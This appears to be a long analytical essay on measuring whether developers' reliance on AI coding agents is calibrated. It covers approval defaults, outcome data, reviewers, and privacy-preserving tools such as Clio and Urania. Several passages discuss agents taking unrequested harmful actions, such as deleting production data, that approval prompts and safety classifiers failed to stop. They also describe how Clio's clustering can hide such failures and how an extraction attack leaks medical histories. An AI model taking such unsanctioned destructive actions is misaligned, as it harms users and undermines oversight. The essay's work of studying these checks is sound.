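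Survivorship bias is also still possible, because the data on each user end when that user leaves. An analyst can compare the first 50 sessions of users who stayed with the first 50 of users who later left. If the two groups auto-approved equally often in those sessions, departures are less likely to explain the trend. Departures could still contribute to it if people left soon after losing trust, so the analyst should also look at each person's last few sessions.

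### The new default of August 2026

A company can change people's behaviour without changing their opinion of the agent. Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that auto mode became the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026. Someone who had never touched the setting might have approved every action by hand on the 13th and almost none on the 14th. If 40% of sessions already ran without prompts, and half of the rest switched with the default, the auto-approve rate would have risen from 40% to 70% overnight.

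The earlier default, manual approval, had the opposite effect. In the February study, 80% of early sessions used manual approval, and some of these probably came from people who hadn't found the setting or hadn't bothered to change it. Their behaviour isn't good evidence that they distrusted the agent.

The available options changed as well. Before auto mode, users who were tired of permission prompts could set up a sandbox, which took work to maintain, or use bypass mode, which Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations. A cautious developer might have rejected both but accepted auto mode because they trust its classifier, even if they trust the agent no more than before.

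Much depends on the setting, as other products show. Under a similar arrangement at Cursor, the agent stops to ask the user something in only about 7% of chats.

Anthropic didn't change the default for everyone at once, which created groups that an analyst could compare.

| Group | What happened in August | What their behaviour could show |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team users with no default of their own | New sessions started in auto mode | How many people go along with a default |
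| Users who had set a different default | Some saw a one-time question about switching | What people choose when the product makes them decide |
| Users with a pinned default, or one set by a Team administrator | Nothing | How behaviour changed without the switch |
| Enterprise and API users | Auto mode remained optional for the time being | How behaviour changed without the switch |

Difference-in-differences uses the unaffected groups to estimate what would have happened without the new default. Suppose the auto-approve rate rises from 40% to 75% on the plans that switched, and from 30% to 35% among Enterprise users. The estimated effect of the new default is (75 − 40) − (35 − 30), or 30 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new default. That is uncertain here, because administrators set rules for many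 Enterprise users, and Enterprise users might adopt a new model at a different pace.

A price change also complicates the comparison. On 7 August, one week before auto mode became the default, Anthropic stopped charging users on the affected plans for the extra tokens that auto mode's classifier uses. An analyst with daily data could look at that week separately to get some idea of the effect of price.

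RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study that applied the same method to Cursor, after it made its agent the default way to generate code. Weekly code merges rose by 39% in 24 organisations with access to Cursor, relative to 8 without it, and there was no significant change in how often people reverted code. This shows that a new default can come with a large change in what people do, but not that they trusted the agent more, and the comparison group was small.

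Comparisons are weaker evidence of an effect when people choose whether to use a tool or feature. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests, but productive developers may have been more likely to turn it on. Similarly, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) uses difference-in-differences to estimate Cursor's effect on software projects, but the projects' developers chose whether to adopt Cursor, and they may have done so just as their work was about to speed up.

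### Randomising the default

A company could avoid these problems by randomly assigning half of its users a default of manual approval and the other half a default of auto-approve, while letting anyone change the setting. The two groups would be alike on average in their tasks, skills and opinions, so a difference in behaviour would have to come from the default.

The experiment would also show how many people care about the setting. Suppose 20% of users auto-approve when manual approval is the default, and 80% do so when auto-approve is the default. Then 20% want auto-approve enough to turn it on, 20% want manual approval enough to switch to it, and the remaining 60% accept whichever setting they are given. This assumes that nobody would switch away from both defaults.

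Running the experiment with both new and experienced users could separate trust from inertia. The table gives two hypothetical results, each consistent with the trend Anthropic found under the old default.

| Share of users who auto-approve | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Manual default, in either case | 20% | 40% |
| Auto-approve default, if people only get round to changing the setting | 80% | 80% |
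| Auto-approve default, if people drop their objections | 50% | 80% |

If experience only makes people more likely to change a setting they already wanted to change, the share who insist on manual approval is 20% among both new and experienced users. If experience leads people to drop their objections, that share falls from 50% to 20%. This would be much better evidence of growing trust, although some people may have dropped their objections because they were tired of the prompts. The February data cover only the manual default, so they are consistent with both explanations.

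A third group could have no default and have to choose a setting before starting. This would remove most of the inertia. It would also help with the problem that people may take defaults as advice. A user who keeps auto mode may be trusting Anthropic's judgement about the agent instead of forming their own.

A company that plans to change the default for everyone can still measure the effect by switching customers in a random order and comparing those who have switched with those who haven't yet. Anthropic staggered its change by type of plan, so the customers who switched early differed from those who switched later. Randomising whole organisations would be better than randomising individuals, because colleagues copy each other's settings.

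The analyst should compare everyone assigned to each default, including people who changed it, since those who keep a setting are a self-selected group. Randomising separately at each level of experience would also help. Dylan Walsh, writing for MIT's business school, reports that access to an AI coding tool raised productivity most among newer and more junior employees, and a new default might affect them differently too. A company shouldn't assign anyone at random to bypass mode, but it could reasonably compare manual approval with auto mode because it has already used both as defaults.

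Randomising the default tests whether experience changes what people want, but not whether their trust is calibrated. To test calibration, a company could give a more reliable model to randomly chosen users a few months before the rest, without telling either group which model they have. If trust is calibrated, people with the more reliable model should come to auto-approve more of the tasks on which it has improved, but no more of the others. If auto-approval rises equally in both groups, people are responding to the passage of time rather than the agent's performance. The trial would have to last well over six weeks, since Cursor's users took four to six weeks to start giving better models harder work.

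## Judging trust by what happened afterwards

Many companies record what happens after users accept an agent's work, including failed tests, reverted code, system failures and customer complaints. If an analyst could trace each of these events to the action that caused it, the records would provide some of the ground truth that approval logs lack.

### Judged and verified success

In its June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic measured success in two ways, both from session transcripts. For judged success, a classifier labeled each transcript by whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. Verified success also required at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, a commit or pull request that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

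The stricter measure gives much lower rates. A session was "in trouble" if the transcript contained verified evidence of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts.

| Outcome | Novices at the task | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |

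Many sessions without verified success may still have gone well. For instance, if the agent only explained some code, there may be no commit or test to find.

A bigger problem is that some signs of success are also acts of reliance. If a developer commits the agent's code unread and then thanks the agent, the commit and the thanks both count as signs of success. People in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, but Anthropic suggests that managers may just be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. Tests that pass are more independent evidence, but the agent may have written them, and they may not cover the part of the code that is wrong.

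The method may also explain part of the gap between novices and other users. Because the expertise ratings depend partly on what users ask the agent to verify, someone who asks it to run the tests looks more expert and also leaves more evidence of success. The gap in partial success doesn't depend on such evidence, so expertise probably does help.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe real-world outcomes, such as whether people used the code from a session or threw it away.

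### Luck and late errors

Even a perfect record wouldn't show that the user was right to rely on the agent. Suppose a developer approves ten commands without reading them, and each has a 2% chance of doing serious harm. There is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none of them will, and the developer will then seem to have judged well. Over 1,000 such commands, about 20 would do serious harm, so outcomes are better evidence over long periods or across large groups than in one session.

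Some errors appear only after the session ends. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed pull requests for 90 days after developers merged them into shared code. The pull requests came from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025, so the results describe older versions of these agents.

| Who wrote the pull request | Share merged | Share of merged work later reverted |
|---|---|---|
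| Codex | 82.6% | 6.1% |
| Humans | 76.4% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 12.5% |

Developers accepted Codex's work most often and reverted it least, as we would expect if they relied more on better work. But inattention could produce the same pattern, because someone who barely reads a pull request is unlikely to reject it and may not notice its faults later. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that decisions on Codex pull requests took a median of less than an hour, compared with 13 hours for Copilot. Quick decisions could mean the changes were simple or that people hardly looked at them.

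Kraishan identified reverts from commit messages, so the revert rates also miss cases where a developer rewrites faulty code without mentioning it. The rates partly reflect how hard the work was too, because people gave different agents different tasks.

Counting rewrites as well would catch more errors, but the results depend heavily on the method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of merged code and analysed them in 88 ways. When they compared Devin's code with human code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only 3 did. Code from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code whichever method they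 used, though the size of the difference varied.

Code that lasts isn't necessarily good, since faulty code can survive when nobody checks it. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all the committed code, compared with 55.9% when users and the agent shared the writing. They couldn't tell whether the agent's work was better or users were less critical. However, a security scanner found about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per committed line in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. The projects may have differed, and scanners can raise false alarms, but an analyst who judged code by how much of it users kept would have rated these sessions higher despite the additional vulnerabilities reported.

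Serious incidents are harder to dismiss, but they are rare, and someone has to notice them and trace them to the agent. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of bug fixes written by agents, found that outright bugs were less common than other quality problems but often of the highest severity. Such a bug could stay in a company's code for months while the company received few complaints.

### Refused actions have no outcome

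When a user refuses an agent's action, nobody finds out what it would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI model with its loan officers. When the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check who was right from the repayment records. It had no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have approved.

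Later outcomes can therefore fill in only the row for accepted actions in an agent's four-cell table. Suppose a user approves 970 of 1,000 actions and refuses 30, and 10 of the approved actions turn out to be harmful.

| If the 30 refused actions were | Catch rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| All acceptable | 0 of 10 (0%) | 30 of 990 (3%) |
| All harmful | 30 of 40 (75%) | 0 of 960 (0%) |

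The same outcomes could come from a user who caught none of the harmful actions or one who caught three-quarters of them. Outcome data also doesn't show underreliance, so a company that scored users by the number of incidents they caused would give its best score to someone who refused everything.

An analyst can sometimes examine what the user refused, such as the code in a rejected pull request. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that only 35.7% of the rejected agent pull requests in the study by Peralta and colleagues were clear agent failures. The other rejections weren't necessarily mistakes, because a project may no longer need a change that works. As with interrupted turns, a company could also run a refused command on a copy of the project in a sandbox, though this might not reveal harm to outside systems.

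A randomised trial can avoid part of the problem without examining any refusals. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who compared judges' decisions with and without AI advice. The same reasoning would apply if a company randomly assigned users to two designs of permission prompt and each group answered 10,000 prompts.

| | Old design | New design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
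| Actions refused | 300 | 400 | +100 |
| Harmful actions approved | 100 | 60 | −40 |

Because of the random assignment, both groups should face about the same number of harmful actions. If 40 fewer got through under the new design, users must have refused 40 more of them. The other 60 extra refusals must have blocked acceptable actions. The company still doesn't know either group's catch rate, but it can decide whether stopping 40 harmful actions is worth blocking 60 acceptable ones.

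This assumes that one decision doesn't affect the next case. That is reasonable for separate defendants but doubtful for an agent, which may respond to a refusal by trying something else. An analyst could avoid this problem by comparing only the first prompt in each session.

### The same standard can give different results

An analyst might still look for overtrust by comparing how often users' approved actions go wrong. The economist Gary Becker proposed a similar test for discrimination. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be holding minority applicants to a higher standard. Researchers later applied the test to police searches. If searches of one group find drugs or weapons less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence.

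*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how this test can mislead. The made-up users below show the same problem with approvals. Each user knows the risk of every action and approves an action if its risk is below a personal limit.

| User | Approves any risk below | Risk of the actions proposed | Approved actions that go wrong |
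|---|---|---|---|
| Test writer | 10% | Some 1%, some 20% | 1% |
| Database engineer | 10% | Some 8%, some 20% | 8% |
| Contractor | 25% | 65% of them 1%, 35% of them 21% | 8% |

The database engineer's approved actions fail eight times as often as the test writer's, though both users apply the same standard. The contractor has the same failure rate as the database engineer but approves actions that the engineer would refuse. Users' failure rates don't reveal their standards, because a failure rate is an average over everything a user approves, while the standard depends on the riskiest action they would still approve. This problem is called infra-marginality because most approved actions fall well inside the user's limit, or margin.

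Knowing how often each person approves may not help. In a hypothetical case from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Officers could produce these figures by searching red drivers who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband and blue drivers who have at least a 35% chance, which disadvantages red drivers. They could also produce the same figures with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which disadvantages blue drivers.

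Simoiu and colleagues developed a "threshold test" that estimates thresholds and the distribution of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that comparing success rates could mislead in practice. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) points out that the test can also reveal a double standard when two groups have the same success rate.

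The threshold test would be less useful for detecting overtrust in an agent because it assumes that people estimate risks correctly. In the model, if an officer thinks a driver has a 30% chance of carrying contraband, the chance really is 30%. Users who trust an agent too much underestimate its risks, but the test would make them look like people who know the risks and accept them.

### When records can prove a mistake

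Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, showed that records of decisions and outcomes can prove that someone predicts risks badly only under further assumptions. A judge who releases a defendant with a poor record may have learned something reassuring in court, or may think detention is especially harmful in that case. A user who approves a risky-looking command may likewise know something about the project that isn't in the log.

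Two assumptions make a proof possible:

- **Equal stakes.** Some recorded differences between cases affect how likely a bad outcome is, but not how much the person minds it or minds refusing.
- **A ceiling on the unknown.** The analyst can work out the largest share of refused cases that could have gone wrong.

The analyst then looks for cases that the person has ranked in the wrong order. When the stakes are equal, a sensible person refuses the riskier cases and approves the safer ones. The person has made a systematic mistake if the approved cases of one kind go wrong more often than the refused cases of another kind could have if they had been approved.

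Suppose a company assigns its agents' requests to reviewers at random, so that each reviewer sees the same mix. A strict reviewer approves 60% of build commands, and 1% of those turn out to be harmful, which is 0.6% of all build commands. A lenient reviewer approves 98%, and 1% of those also turn out to be harmful, which is 0.98% of the total. Even if the 2% that the lenient reviewer refused were all harmful, at most 2.98% of build commands would be harmful. Subtracting the 0.6% that the strict reviewer approved leaves at most 2.38% of all build commands that were harmful and that the strict reviewer refused. Since the strict reviewer refused 40% of build commands, at most about 6% of those refusals were of harmful commands.

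If the strict reviewer also approves Python scripts, and 10% of those go wrong, the reviewer is refusing the safer commands and approving the riskier ones. If the stakes are the same for both kinds of command, neither private knowledge nor unusual risk tolerance can explain this.

Rambachan applied the test to bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013, where judges were assigned to cases almost at random. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear in court. The true share could be higher, because the test counts only mistakes that no private information or permitted set of priorities could explain, so a judge with poor judgement could still pass.

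Ordinary agent telemetry rarely meets either assumption. Developers choose their own tasks, so no two see the same mix of actions, and most care more about a production database than a test file. A team that approves requests from a shared queue would come closest to meeting the assumptions.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic has used later evidence of harm to compare manual approval with auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a production database would score 7. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

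Harm with a severity of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, and Anthropic concluded that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. In this made-up example, the two modes are equally dangerous:

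| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| All flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode's advantage could also be larger than the real figures show. Readers can't tell, because Anthropic didn't publish the number of flagged sessions, the total number of sessions in each mode or the reasons for the flags.

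Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If users were already doing so, the agent had more opportunities to damage those systems in manual sessions, so more serious harm could occur in those sessions even if users checked carefully.

The 6.3% also doesn't measure how often people approved a harmful action they had seen. In manual mode, users' saved rules let many commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may have come from commands that nobody was asked about. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules so that the classifier can check the commands they cover.

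The opt-in requirement limits who the results describe. A company with especially sensitive systems may be less willing to share its data, and its users may behave differently.

Comparing harm per session is likely biased against auto mode. Anthropic says the agent works for longer stretches in that mode, which gives it more time to do harm in each session. Measuring harm per action would correct for this.

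The comparison of real sessions is some evidence for auto mode, but the planted commands are better evidence about attention, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic could improve the comparison by assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of all sessions. That would show which mode lets less harm through, but not whether people who approve actions by hand trust the agent too much.

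### What pull-request review can add

When an agent's work goes into a pull request, a reviewer can judge the finished change and say why they accept or reject it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about how they review pull requests. Each answered matching questions about work written by people and work written mainly by AI.

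| Reviewers' answers | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Their initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| They approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They block approval if they can't settle a doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They pause if nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

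A permission log contains none of this reasoning. If a company asked reviewers to record their reasons, it could later check which kinds of evidence led to sound approvals.

The survey recorded what reviewers say they do and didn't check it against their actual reviews. Greater caution also doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. In Kraishan's data, developers merged only 43.0% of Copilot's pull requests, compared with 76.4% of those by people, yet the revert rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. This might mean that reviewers are too wary of AI, but strict review may also have kept out the worst of Copilot's work. Revert rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't cover rejected changes.

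Reviewers also miss errors. In an experiment described in the survey paper, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code changes. Labelling a change as human or AI work had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. A reviewer's approval is therefore least reliable as ground truth for complicated work, where users most need a second opinion.

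Even so, a company could fill in all four cells for file edits by saving a random sample of accepted and refused edits and asking two experienced reviewers to judge each one without knowing what the user had decided. The reviewers' disagreements would show how uncertain the ground truth was. Commands would be harder to judge this way, because a reviewer reading one a week later may not know which files or servers it would have affected at the time.

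## What privacy protection removes from view

Judging a sample of edits requires reading users' code, which Anthropic's researchers generally can't do. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic said that privacy constraints kept it from inspecting the underlying data by hand. For this kind of research it built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, which reports only on groups of conversations.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for studying usage in aggregate. People tell AI systems personal and business secrets. Human reviewers might have to read distressing material, and they could not read all of the millions of messages that arrive each day. Companies also hesitate to release data that could help their competitors.

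Clio is useful for questions that depend on what happened in a session, such as why a user interrupted the agent or whether an approval was wise. Simple counts, such as how many permission prompts users approved, don't require it.

### From a session to a cluster

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent proposes 40 actions and the developer approves them all, including deleting a folder that holds the only copy of a customer's records.

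Clio first has a model answer questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. In the version Tamkin and colleagues published, the model had to keep open-ended answers to two sentences or fewer and leave out names and other proper nouns. For this session, it might write that the user asked for help freeing disk space. Even if it mentioned the deletion, it would omit the folder's name, which may have been the only clue that the folder mattered.

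Next, Clio turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers whose numbers are close together. The session joins a cluster of other requests to free disk space, most of which ended well. Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, using a sample of the short answers. Finally, a model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that contains private information, including details that could identify a small company. A researcher might see the title "Free up disk space and remove unneeded files" and the number of conversations, but nothing about the lost records.

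Tamkin and colleagues tested most of these steps.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| People compared 200 conversations with their summaries | 96% of the summaries were accurate |
| People checked whether conversations fitted their clusters | About 3% did not clearly belong |
| Clio sorted 19,476 synthetic conversations into known topics | 94% accuracy |
| Clio did the same with synthetic conversations on harmful topics | 84% accuracy |
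| The auditor judged 1,237 examples, about half of them with private details | 98% accuracy |

In a separate privacy test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

These results are less reassuring for a study of calibration. The summaries most often failed on long conversations with several topics, where they left out some of the user's requests. A session with dozens of actions is prone to the same omission. The accuracy tests also mostly concerned topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 tests did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, so nobody should cite the accuracy figures for such findings. Judging whether a user should have trusted the agent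 is at least as hard as answering those questions.

Anthropic doesn't give the minimum cluster sizes in that appendix. It also keeps the number of clusters secret, because people could use that number to work out how much coordinated abuse would go undetected.

These limits are partly a policy choice. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised staff can then read conversations its systems have flagged.

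### Rare mistakes disappear

Suppose a study covers 250,000 sessions, and in 25 of them a user approved the destruction of important data. The model describes these events in different ways, so they fall into five clusters of five. If the minimum is 20 conversations, none of these clusters can appear. Anthropic says it also merges clusters that are too small, so the 25 sessions might appear under a vague heading with unrelated sessions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones.

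A researcher could avoid clustering by having the model classify every session by whether the user approved the destruction of important data, then having Clio count the results. But suppose the model finds all 25 real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other sessions. That adds about 1,250 false alarms, so 98% of the flagged sessions are mistakes. Ordinarily, a researcher would read the 1,275 flagged sessions and discard the mistakes, but researchers using Clio can't read individual sessions.

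The wording of the question can make this worse. If researchers require the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor. A question such as "What did the user fail to check?" would make almost every user look careless. Anthropic recommends including an answer such as "nothing notable" and warns that cluster descriptions tend to reflect the worst interpretation of the conversations.

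Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how hard such errors are to catch. In a pilot, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions for Clio and received only categories and percentages. They first tried the questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the model.

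### What a group average hides

Clio can cross-tabulate one answer with another, so if it could identify which of the agent's outputs were right, it could produce the four-cell table for all users combined. That table could still misrepresent individual users.

Suppose two developers each receive 100 outputs from an agent. The first uses it for easy work, where it is right 95 times, and accepts every output. The second uses it for hard work, where it is right 50 times, and rejects half of the outputs at random.

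| | Right outputs | Right outputs refused | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Second developer | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Both combined | 145 | 25 (17%) | 55 | 25 (45%) |

Neither developer can tell good outputs from bad, but their combined catch rate of 45% and false-refusal rate of 17% make it look as if they have some ability to do so. The rates differ only because the developer who refuses more outputs also receives more wrong ones.

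An analyst would have to score each person separately to notice this, but Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says Clio never analyses the behaviour of a specific individual or customer. Each study in the pilot also drew its own random sample, so researchers could not follow people from one study to the next.

Anthropic could calculate each user's score inside its secure system and release only the number of users in each range, such as those with catch rates between 0% and 20%. It already links sessions to accounts to show how auto-approval varies with experience. But it would have to relax its stated policy, and it would need many decisions from each user for which it knew the right answer.

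### The 73% figure

Classifier error also distorts figures for common behaviour. The February study examined 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, each a single action by an agent. Claude classified 73% of them as having a human in the loop in some way.

In manual checks, Anthropic found that Claude was nearly always correct when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it might count a person as involved because an agent is moderating a post they wrote, even though they aren't directing the agent. If the 27% of calls labeled as having no involvement really had none, then 73% is an upper bound on the share that did, and each call mislabeled as involving a human puts the true share further below it.

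An analyst who knows how often the classifier makes each kind of error can correct for them:

Reported share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Suppose a human was really involved in 60% of calls. Claude detects 98% of those, and also sees a human in 20% of the calls that had none:

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 20% = 66.8%

Rearranging the equation recovers the true share from the reported one:

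True share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here that is (66.8 − 20) ÷ (98 − 20), or 60%. Anthropic's main report doesn't give the error rates needed to correct the real figure. The next table shows how much these rates matter if Claude detects 98% of real involvement.

| False-positive rate | True share if Claude reports 73% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 73% |
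| 20% | 68% |
| 40% | 57% |

Errors also affect comparisons, such as the gap in human involvement between the simplest tasks (87% of calls) and complex ones (67%). If Claude had a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 20% for both groups, the true figures would be 86% and 60%, a wider gap than Anthropic reported. The true gap could instead be narrower if Claude wrongly detected human involvement more often on simple tasks than on complex ones. Anthropic would have to measure the error rates separately for each level of complexity to find out which is the case.

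### Actions without a session

Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests on its public API into sessions. It can see that an agent deleted a file, but may not know whether the deletion was the first step of a task or the last, or whether a user complained afterwards.

Counting individual actions also gives more weight to agents that take many of them. Suppose one agent takes 900 actions without a human, while 100 other agents take one action each with a human involved. Then 10% of the actions involve a human, even though 99% of the agents do.

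The usage data also doesn't show later review by a customer's staff. If an agent prepares 50 invoices alone and an accountant checks them all before they go out, Claude may classify every action as having no human involved. People could therefore eventually check the results of more than 73% of actions, because that figure is an upper bound only on the involvement Claude could infer from each call's context.

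### Privacy by adding noise

Clio relies on models to recognise and remove private details. Tamkin and colleagues accept that no single layer of protection is perfect, and say that Clio's detailed descriptions make formal guarantees difficult.

Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. To achieve this, analysts add random noise. For any possible result, the rule is:

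Probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold when "with" and "without" are swapped. ε ("epsilon") sets the strength of the protection, and δ ("delta") is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including someone's conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

*Urania*, a Google system for summarising chatbot conversations (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), applies differential privacy to the kind of work Clio does. It adds noise when it forms clusters of conversations and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips any cluster whose noisy count is too small. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes the summary from the most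 frequent keywords, without seeing the conversations.

The same amount of noise distorts a small count far more than a large one. The table uses the kind of noise Urania adds to cluster sizes, and "typical" means one standard deviation.

| True count | Typical noise if ε = 1 | Typical noise if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 (34% of the count) | 14 (about 350%) |
| 100 | 1.4 (1.4%) | 14 (14%) |
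| 10,000 | 1.4 (0.01%) | 14 (0.1%) |

A company could publish the approval rate for a million prompts this way with almost no loss of accuracy, but it could not report whether users in a small group approved 4 harmful commands or none, at least at the stronger setting.

Liu and colleagues measured the loss on a public set of chatbot conversations. Urania's summaries covered 72% of the topics in ordinary summaries at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, where the number of clusters also fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one example, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary summary mentioned Russian language support, while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Part of the loss came from the clustering method, so better methods might lose less.

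Urania also protects each conversation rather than each user. Someone who has had hundreds of sessions with an agent reveals a pattern that no single session contains. A company would need about 50 times as much noise to hide a person who might add 50 sessions to a count as it would to hide one session. At ε = 1, that noise would typically shift the count by around 70 in either direction, enough to make a count of 100 nearly useless. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

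Measuring calibration also requires knowing how often people accepted right outputs and how often they accepted wrong ones. According to *SHIP* (2026), a study of differentially private summaries, earlier methods mostly release noisy counts for each attribute separately. Separate counts of right outputs and accepted outputs would give only the row and column totals of the four-cell table. A company that planned ahead could treat the four cells as four values of one attribute and add noise to each count. With thousands of cases per cell, it would lose very little accuracy.

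Google already uses Urania on real usage data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of how people generate and edit images, used it to analyse their prompts because its protection doesn't depend on a model redacting private details perfectly.

### What still leaks

Leaving out the raw conversations doesn't guarantee privacy. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, at least one planted string leaked in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any, though only 51 of the 1,835 planted instances (2.8%) leaked.

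Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and automatically redacted anything that looked like an identifier. No planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell 41%, from 54 to 32. The absence of leaks is partly explained by the redaction rules, which covered the patterns of the planted strings. The rules would miss people whom a summary described but didn't name. Clio's instructions forbid personal details and don't ask for quotations, so the leak rate in this experiment isn't an estimate of Clio's.

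In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's design against a deliberate attack. They ran a local copy of the system, not Anthropic's live one, on synthetic medical conversations mixed with real public ones. An attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom could extract the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with nearly 100% precision. Automated auditing missed major leaks. The attack succeeded less often when the dataset was larger.

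The result doesn't contradict Tamkin and colleagues' finding that no private information reached the cluster descriptions, because that finding concerned only accidental leaks. Researchers disagree about whether the attack is practical. It requires adding conversations to the data that Clio analyses, and Anthropic argues that random sampling from so much traffic would be unlikely to select them. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not rule out their attack, and that Clio's privacy depends on the difficulty of inserting enough conversations. They favour formal guarantees, and one of them, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped develop Urania.

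Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per cluster substantially after the audit. This should make users harder to identify, but it will also hide more of the unusual failures that matter most for judging overreliance.

### Other ways to collect the evidence

Companies could avoid part of this trade-off by changing who holds the data, or by asking users for permission.

| Source | Can a researcher read the case? | Can the analysis follow one person? | Main weakness |
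|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, when used for research | No | Not under current policy | Context and rare cases disappear |
| Logs kept by the customer | Yes, if the customer records the content | Yes | Covers one employer, which may use it to monitor staff |
| A panel of users who consent | Yes | Yes | Small and self-selected |
| Counts computed on the user's device | No | Yes, on the device | Covers only what the designers chose to count |

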